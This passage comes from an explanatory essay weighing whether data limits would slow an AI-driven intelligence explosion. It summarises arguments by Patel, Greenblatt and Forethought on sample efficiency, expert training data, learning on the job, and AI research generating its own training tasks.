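| 4 | 0.06 months | 0.1 months | 2.1 months |

The first step takes six months in both cases, so its length wouldn't show which kind of delay a laboratory faced. By the fourth step, one laboratory needs about three days and the other still needs two months. Progress in the last column never slows, but it can't exceed one step every two months.

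The argument therefore depends more on whether people have to take part in every step than on equal handicaps. Forethought thinks they won't have to. If an AI is bad at some part of AI research, the company can watch it fail at real work, and other AIs can write demonstrations, tests and environments to correct the weakness. On that view, human experts are needed only in the early stages. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but that still allows a much larger delay than the 25 per cent in Greenblatt's estimate for a freeze on spending.

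### How much more data models need than people

Patel doubts that AI will stop needing data so easily. In the June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens gets 100,000 times as much data, and one trained on 200 trillion gets a million times as much. Economists and AI researchers call the amount a learner gets from each example its sample efficiency.

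One reply is that evolution did the equivalent of pre-training. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 per cent codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good learning rules, but the genome is too small to store most of what an adult knows. Another reply is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch, which might add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf miss much of this and are just as intelligent.

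Larger models learn more from each token, but not nearly enough to close the gap. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla law that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text to reach the same loss. With the corrected version of the law, the saving is about sevenfold. Training on the same text many times can be worth up to 16 times as much text, so even if the two gains multiplied fully, the combined gain would be little more than 100-fold.

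The comparison is less informative about expert data than about web text. Patel argues that trained models still need hundreds of experts for each new skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a programming language. Yet Surge and Mercor got large gains from fewer than 2,000 tasks, which suggests the gap between models and people is much smaller after pre-training, even if the models mainly learned better habits.

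A model with poor sample efficiency can also still make economic sense. Patel points out that a company trains a model once and then uses what it learned in billions of conversations. Training a model on every public code repository can therefore be worthwhile, even though it would be absurd to make a person read them all before writing a program. Poor sample efficiency matters most for work that a laboratory can't prepare for in advance and for discoveries that nobody has made yet.

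### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, gives the example of a biologist whose job included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argues that most jobs involve a hundred such judgements a day, and that nobody has to build a training pipeline for a human assistant, who picks up how one laboratory prepares its slides and then learns the next small task.

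Patel concludes from this that there is little point in paying experts to teach models Excel in advance if the models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. Because laboratories buy so many Excel tasks, Patel suspects they privately expect that models won't learn on the job soon.

The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because laboratories could expect models to learn on the job in three years and still want to sell a useful spreadsheet assistant now. Patel also accepts that it makes sense to teach common tools once rather than in every office. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel says laboratories are currently throwing away their most valuable data. If Patel is right that on-the-job learning will be the main source of progress after human-level AI, paid expert tasks should eventually become less important, because models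 will learn from the work itself.

Greenblatt's answer was to train models in many unfamiliar situations, with limited resources and lasting consequences for mistakes, until they can learn quickly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt suggested that such a model could start work at the chipmaker TSMC without having studied TSMC's processes. It would learn them on the job, through something like a much stronger version of how today's models learn from information in a prompt.

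Forethought supports this by distinguishing a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained to play chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same learning method to master both. The transformer, designed for text, also works for images and for controlling robots. A method that AI researchers develop on digital tasks could therefore work on jobs they never tested it on. This is a good reason to expect new learning methods to apply widely, but it doesn't show that AI can find one that learns as efficiently as a person.

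Even an AI that learns efficiently would need some data from each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Companies may refuse to allow this, since their staff's knowledge is often what sets them apart from competitors. Forethought expects many to accept deals in which the AI uses what it learns only for them. It guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

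### AI research as a source of its own data

AI research may be better placed than biology or chipmaking because AI companies can cheaply create practice tasks for it, such as speeding up the training of a small model. Partial success on these tasks is easy to measure, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether an unfinished proof is half right. When an AI finds a method that works in real research, the company can also turn the experiment that tested it into a new training task. Research would then produce some of the data about new techniques that the paradigm tax assumes is missing.

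Tests give a mixed picture of how far this has gone. Benjamin Jones cites PaperBench, a 2025 test in which AI had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 separately graded steps. The best model scored 21 per cent. In Jones's model of research, handing that share of researchers' tasks to AI could speed up research at most 3.6-fold, even if AI did them infinitely well. AI models have improved a great deal since the test, but reproducing a paper is easier than deciding what to study, because somebody has already chosen the question and shown that the method works.

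By August 2026, Greenblatt judged that AI could do machine-learning research about as well as a mediocre human researcher, though mediocre researchers don't help much, and that its research taste was improving along with its other abilities. AI still lacked a feel for the details, such as which experiments to run and which settings to try, more than it lacked deep insight. People acquire that feel through years of practice, and few write it down.

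Patel still questioned how a laboratory would know whether a new model was good at work that can't be checked quickly. OpenAI learned that GPT-4.5 was disappointing partly by using it. Greenblatt replied that trials lasting a few days would give some evidence, and that AI could transform the world through research, chip design and robotics even if it stayed poor at politics. After the debate, Patel wrote that Greenblatt had made a good case that several years of progress could happen in a single year.
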